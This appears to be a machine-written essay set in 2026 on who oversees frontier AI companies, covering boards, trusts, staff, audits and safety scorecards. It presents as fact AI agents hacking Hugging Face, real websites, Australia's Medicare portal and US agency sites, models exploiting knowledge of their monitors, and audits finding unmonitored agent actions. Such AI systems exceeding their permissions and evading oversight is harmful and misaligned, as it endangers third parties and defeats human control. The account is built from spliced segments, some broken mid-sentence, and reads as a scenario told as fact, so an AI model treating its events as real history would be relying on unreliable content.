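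When the danger comes from the people using a model, releasing it can be much riskier than keeping it for internal use. Suppose a model will do whatever anyone asks, including design a virus, and its developer adds a filter that misses one in 1,000 dangerous requests. If the model is released and a thousand criminals each try a hundred times, they will get about 100 dangerous answers. If it is kept internal and the company's carefully screened staff includes one such criminal, a hundred tries give that person roughly a 10% chance of getting an answer. The model would be unsafe to release but quite safe to use for AI research under honest managers.

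Patel replies that a company whose monitors can't catch a model helping with a weapon can't trust them to catch a group of rogue agents either. This is partly right, since both tasks may rely on software that reads the model's reasoning. But a company filtering public use has to judge the intentions of millions of strangers within seconds without annoying too many of them. Staff monitoring agents inside the company can cut them off from the internet, tolerate more false alarms and review records later. Their task is harder in one way, though, because a capable model may have information about how its monitors work.

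The companies' record on internal monitoring is concerning. July's attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased OpenAI models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic unintentionally gave models open internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the models hacked real websites three times during those runs. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its old records.

Patel's claim therefore holds for the cheating and concealment that Mills's sources described. A company that withholds a model because of such behavior should be at least as reluctant to let it work on a successor. The claim is much weaker for a model like Astra, which OpenAI delayed because of its hacking abilities.

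Keeping a model internal increases the risk of one kind of misuse, a seizure of power by its managers. A perfectly obedient model is safest for building successors if its managers are honest, but most dangerous if they want to seize power. Better safeguards against outside users don't reduce this risk. Releasing the model would reduce it somewhat by giving others similar abilities, but the remaining protection would be a model that sometimes disobeys its owners.

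### Rules that tell a model to refuse its makers

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing the values and conduct it wants the model to have. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic also asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that such a seizure has always needed, and to refuse, "even if the request comes from Anthropic", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

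Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how people are acquiring it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the people acquiring it are acting openly. Under this test, a company can legitimately gain power by winning customers with a better product, but not by planting hidden loyalties in government software. OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Claude's constitution, is less specific. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

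A model that follows these rules would restore some of the protection that human workers provide. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusals away, and developers already make versions without safeguards for testing. Anthropic's constitution was written for its "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Model 2 was never meant for general access, and outsiders cannot tell from the constitution alone how much of it applies to such a model.

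Refusal is also risky, because a model that judges whether its orders are legitimate might get it wrong. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about Claude in military operations. Because of this risk, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to take part rather than try to stop a suspected plot by force or deception. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's good character can never replace democratic checks, and that no party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Boaz Barak, who wrote it, works on AI safety and is associated with OpenAI, but speaks only for himself.

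### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can test whether the public version of Claude refuses to help plan a coup. But the result is weak evidence about a model Anthropic keeps for internal use, or about a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Ordinary customers and most researchers have only the fourth team's level of access to the public Claude, and no access to internal models.

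METR's investigation shows how much more an outsider with privileged access can learn. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

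The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are credible, but a company with something to hide could also give them.

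Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. These evaluators could probably confirm that a widely used internal model exists and see what staff do with it. They would be less likely to find a secret loyalty planted in a model by a few senior people, because those people could hide it from ordinary employees too.

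Since January 2026, California law has also required large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. After the Axios report, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees who are sounding the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

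## Whether boards, trusts and staff can restrain a company's leaders

Employees who think a model is unsafe can go to the press or to Congress, but someone inside the company with the power to stop the model could act faster. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and some AI companies have added a trust, a foundation or a safety committee with special powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test for such powers. A company should name the person who can stop a system, and show that someone has used this power or tested it while outsiders watched.

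It is not clear that the board, trust or staff of any leading American developer can restrain its leaders. No board, trust or shareholder is publicly known to have overruled a chief executive on whether to release or withhold a model.

| Developer | Who could overrule its chief executive on a release | Who chooses those people | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The foundation's directors | Planned |
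| Anthropic | The board | A trust elects four directors, the founders in effect three | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Shareholders, with just over half the votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet, 2004 |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | The board, in theory | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes | June 2026 |
| Meta | The board, in theory | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half the votes | 2012 |

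### Five days at OpenAI

The best evidence of how much power a board has in practice comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal authority to dismiss him. They governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, they had no duty to make money for investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. Four of the six directors supported the decision, and the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

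Altman's supporters had no votes either, but the company could not run without them. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that the staff held valuable equity, and that the dismissal seemed likely to ruin OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion. Within five days Altman was set to return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

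OpenAI's board could remove Altman in an afternoon, but it could not run the company without him. If nearly all the staff had left, the directors would still have had the weights of GPT-4, but Microsoft already had a licence to the technology and would have had the staff as well.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The directors told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, so employees never had to choose between their equity and a specific danger. The episode therefore doesn't simply show that money defeated safety. A board with good evidence that a model was dangerous might keep more of the staff on its side, especially if it only wanted to delay a release. Even so, a chief executive who defies a board now knows that a dismissal can fail.

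The directors had also lacked information they would have needed to stop a release. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### OpenAI's new foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider not only profit but also a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, however, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

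On paper, this power over releases is much more direct than the 2023 board's power to dismiss Altman. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. But many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards, and Whitehead adds in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of them joined after Altman's return. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

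Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's delay of Astra in 2026 shows that the company can hold a model back, but not whether anyone had to overrule Altman.

A stock market listing need not change the foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would put a daily price on the foundation's 26% stake and make the financial cost of delaying a model more obvious.

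### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued to force it back to a nonprofit structure, CGTN (2026) reports. He owns most of the votes in a competitor, so he would have gained from winning. But the case brought out emails from 2017 in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They said they therefore opposed any structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

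Herbst's *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) argues that the companies keep racing, even though their leaders fear the technology, because each leader distrusts the others and believes he would develop it more safely. The emails fit that account of OpenAI's early years, but commercial competition would probably produce a race even if the leaders trusted one another.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, which was Musk's main complaint. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk said he would appeal.

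California's attorney general had more success than Musk in restraining OpenAI. State officials supervise charities, so OpenAI had a strong reason to settle their objections before it restructured. The resulting agreement includes the safety committee's power to halt a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel told anxious investors that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

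Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it could replace the directors it elects with people willing to do so. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill all four alone.

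The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed its shares in November. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a board committee that includes Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

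Trustees own no Anthropic shares, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the founders helped choose the original trustees, and the job pays hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Cory Weinberg and Valida Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In August, one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he had been lenient with the company, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason not to antagonise its leaders.

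It is also unclear how a dispute over a release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy left release decisions to the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, who had to share their conclusions with the board and the trust.

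An empty board seat can give the chief executive the deciding vote in such a dispute. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) worked out that in October the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacancy. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to block a model and the other three had disagreed, Amodei would have decided.

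### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers who designed the trust calling this a "failsafe". The essay's concern is that if a few large investors could abolish the trust, its power over the board would last only as long as they tolerated it.

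Anthropic's stock listing changed who could overrule the trust. The seven founders now jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees can receive Class E shares roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, but these shares carry votes only on certain special matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

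If he is right, the trust can restrain Anthropic's founders as long as enough of the staff agree with it, which means Anthropic has written into its rules something like what happened at OpenAI in 2023. That may be a real protection at a company where many people worry about catastrophe, but it is weakest when a popular founder wants to release a lucrative model.

Outside investors have much less say. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. The founders own about 240 million shares each, together roughly 10% of the company, but their Class F share outvotes all the public shareholders combined. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Amodei can't direct the Class F share alone. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as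 the ordinary shareholders' votes, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Shareholders therefore can't vote Amodei out for withholding a model, which is the main argument for this structure. But he may still feel pressure to release models to pay Anthropic's bills. Zinner reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the offering, enough to cover the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic can afford to withhold one model, but probably not several in a row.

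There is little evidence yet that preparing to sell shares to the public made Anthropic or OpenAI less careful. In September, Anthropic released models whose safeguards interrupted users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, while OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic's customers had been complaining about needless refusals, so it had a good reason for the change even without a listing.

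### Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Meta

At Google DeepMind, Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai and Alphabet's board can overrule him, but Pichai could also order the release of a model that Hassabis wanted to withhold. According to The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without one.

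Musk has no boss at SpaceX. Mukunda's *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance* notes that he is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, and has 85% of the votes while owning about 42% of the company. Only the class of shares he controls can vote to remove him, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism*. People who bought shares in the June listing also gave up the right to bring class actions. At Meta, Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes with less than 15% of the shares.

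A serious defence of founder control is that a founder who can't be dismissed can refuse investors who want to sell a dangerous product. Whitehead also points out that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. But founder control protects the public only if the founder is more careful than the investors. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

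Meta set up an outside body, the Oversight Board, in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. Two of its members argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) that AI companies need overseers who can make binding decisions, control their own membership and publish their reasoning. They are recommending something much like their own board, but their criteria are useful for assessing Anthropic's trust. The trust chooses its own members but has no duty to publish its decisions, and in October the agreement that governs it was still private.

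### Resignations and the Pacing the Frontier letter

The staff who brought Altman back showed how much power employees have when nearly all of them agree. Employees have never used that power to stop a model. Those worried about safety have mostly resigned individually. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

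Critics who resign warn the public and can deprive a company of valuable people, but they also leave the meetings where their colleagues decide about the next model. Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's models for hidden dangers, stayed at the company even though he publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Employees tried collective pressure in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international slowdown. Its more than 1,300 signatories did not threaten to quit, and no chief executive could meet their main demand alone. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of its 5,300 employees, whereas over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter.

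The letter may still have had some influence. Amodei used nearly the same phrase as the title of his September essay, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, although Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down alone. But nobody is known to have overruled Amodei. He chose to slow down and could presumably reverse that decision.

### What staff can safely say

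Employees have a lot to lose by objecting. At the closing price on 20 November, each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $21 billion, and a founder who gave away the promised 80% would still keep over $4 billion. Ordinary employees have much less, but for many of them company stock is probably most of their wealth. A listing could make them more independent, because people who can sell their shares can afford to resign. Until they sell, though, they would lose money if a model were delayed, and the share price reminds them of that every day.

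AI companies have restricted what current and former staff can say publicly. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the practice. Herbst reports that Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, told the advocacy group Palisade Research that when he joined the company, nobody there was allowed to speak publicly about human extinction.

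Outsiders also hear from an unrepresentative sample of employees. Palisade interviewed twelve current and former staff of three companies and, by October, was still looking for a sceptic willing to appear on camera. Decisions inside the companies are biased the opposite way, because people who think it reckless to build frontier models seldom apply for the work, and some employees who come to think so leave.

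SB 53, the California law that makes large developers report on the risks of using their models internally, also protects some current employees. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and pass reports to their directors every quarter. Such reports could have helped a board like OpenAI's in 2023, which lacked information about its own company.

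SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistle-blower law protects other staff who report illegal conduct. SB 53 does not cover reports to journalists, so it would not protect the people who told Axios about unreleased models in November. It also does not let the attorney general stop a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

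## How outsiders can test whether a gatekeeper deserves trust

Boards, trusts and staff mostly restrain a company's leaders in private. Refused applicants, customers and voters have to judge the gatekeeper from outside, and a careless or selfish gatekeeper can easily produce some of the evidence they see.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or organisation that people rely on. People often misjudge who is trustworthy, trusting swindlers and distrusting honest doctors. O'Neill therefore thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general. Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it, so they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. A poll showing that most customers trust Anthropic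 or OpenAI would not be evidence of these qualities.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argues that to trust someone is to believe they have reason to serve your interests in a particular matter, usually because they want the relationship to continue. For example, a shopkeeper who hopes to see a customer again has a reason not to cheat.

If Hardin is right, a gatekeeper can deserve trust from some people but not others. Anthropic has good reason to treat Cisco well, because Cisco is a valuable customer that could go to OpenAI. It has much less reason to handle a twelve-person firm's application carefully, and it had some reason to treat Windsurf badly once OpenAI seemed about to buy it. Hardin also doubted that most citizens know enough about officials to trust them in his sense. He thought liberal government rests on distrust and limits officials'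 power in case they prove untrustworthy.

An outsider should check whether a gatekeeper is competent, meaning that it knows what its models can do and keeps them under control, and whether it is honest about how well it does both. The outsider should also ask what the gatekeeper gains or loses by treating people fairly. That depends partly on what happens when it breaks a promise, because a gatekeeper that loses nothing by doing so has less reason to keep its promises.

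### Stated values and revised promises

Stated values are the weakest evidence, since publishing them takes almost no effort. They are useful mainly when they are specific enough for outsiders to notice when a gatekeeper departs from them. For example, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

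A promise is better evidence, because outsiders can check whether the company kept it. The most important promises about frontier models were to pause development. Anthropic had agreed to stop development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

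A respectable argument for these revisions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Some companies have therefore made their promises depend on what competitors do, but such a promise may never take effect. If a company will pause only when four rivals also agree, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance of a pause is one in 16.

The timing of a revision also matters. A company may rewrite a hypothetical rule because it has thought of something better, but if the rule is just beginning to apply, the company may only want to escape it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. If so, Anthropic already had its most dangerous model in the month it softened its promise. The timing is a reason to ask whether the two were connected, though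 it doesn't prove that they were, and Anthropic did withhold the model.

How a company behaves after a failure is evidence of its honesty. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, recounts how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted this one. It has since apologised. Görgen is a critic of self-regulation, but others can check these dates.

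The same account also raises doubts about OpenAI's competence. OpenAI had not noticed that its agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered this.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the allegations yet. But the possibility of such a lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to be careful that its own promises don't provide.

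### The Astra delay and other costly choices

A company's promises become more credible when it keeps them to its own disadvantage. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical". The company paused some work on the model and adopted new safety practices, but said it would eventually release Astra.

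The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage, partly because its main rival was not slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, a few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, and her praise is more credible than an Altman ally's would be.

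OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Altman admitted that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued goals their developers had not intended. Several of its safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause was a legitimate effort but that even more researchers would have left without it. A company that cared only about keeping its staff might well have made the same choice, so the delay is only moderate evidence in OpenAI's favour.

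It is also unclear how strict a test Astra had to pass. OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting the safety policy, most of which dated from 2023. It had good reason to, since many of the dangers had been theoretical when it wrote the policy. But a company that rewrites its threshold while holding back a model can release it by making the model safer, relaxing the threshold, or both.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its principles. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

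Outsiders often can't tell whether a gatekeeper has made the sacrifice it claims. When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, outsiders hadn't seen the original date, as Tech Trenches points out, and they won't see the training start. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering. The prospectus is much better evidence than the announcement because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. It still doesn't show that the delay was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

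### Two published scorecards

Outside groups have scored companies to make them easier to compare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a measure of how much AI developers disclose. The researchers choose indicators and companies, gather information, score each company and then let the companies clarify their practices. For this edition they contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

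The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and that neither shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. The fall in the average probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also changed the indicators, which companies they scored and how they gathered information.

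Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. A likely reason is that business customers ask such questions before they buy. Hardin would expect this, since these developers need to satisfy customers who can buy from someone else.

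A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. A gatekeeper could get credit for publishing an unfair policy for choosing users. O'Neill similarly worries that publishing large amounts of information doesn't help people who can't assess it. The index also appeared four months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and its top scorer, IBM, does not build frontier models.

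The AI Safety Index also tries to judge conduct. For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
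|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The scores are more informative than the letters. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Because the six areas count equally, a company can also make up for weakness in one by doing well in another. Improving by a full letter grade in information sharing raises the overall score by about 0.17 points, even if the company's plans for extreme risks remain just as poor.

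A bigger problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The institute also has strong opinions. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous AI immediately. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which did not answer, told AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and some indicators do assume that a developer can control how people use its model.

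No indicator covers how a company treats people who apply for a restricted model, which is the most important omission for anyone worried about gatekeepers. Anthropic, for example, could refuse every small firm that applied and keep the same grade.

### What auditors see, who pays and what they may publish

An auditor can check statements that the people compiling the scorecards have to take on trust. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used company devices, which never left the building.

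METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can catch things a company has missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

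Transluce negotiated somewhat better terms for a six-week assessment that was due to begin in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out:

- Its staff will work at OpenAI and study the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and to those models' unedited reasoning.
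- OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.
- Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can tell the public if this seriously affected its conclusions.
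- Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. Only the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models matters most, because outsiders know least about those models. Still, the committee that can halt a release will see the results, which is better than if only the staff who ran the original tests saw them.

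Transluce avoids an obvious conflict of interest by refusing a fee, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. It hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI could refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron and signed its accounts before both firms collapsed. Anthropic also raised the idea of a common fund in June.

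### Pledges of employee-level access

These terms are much narrower than the companies promised. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions.

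On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Neither Musk's statement nor Hassabis's commits his company to admitting anyone.

Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, though METR's heavily redacted autumn findings suggest that the public may see little of what they learn.

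On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce will do the work described above.

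Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow assignments. She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

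Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the assessments and the choice of organisations but concludes that the assessments do not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, though OpenAI may still keep the promise. Companies can legitimately worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, but that risk was just as obvious when Altman made the promise.

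### The White House accord and its deadlines

OpenAI linked its assessments to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this two-page document on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

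1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

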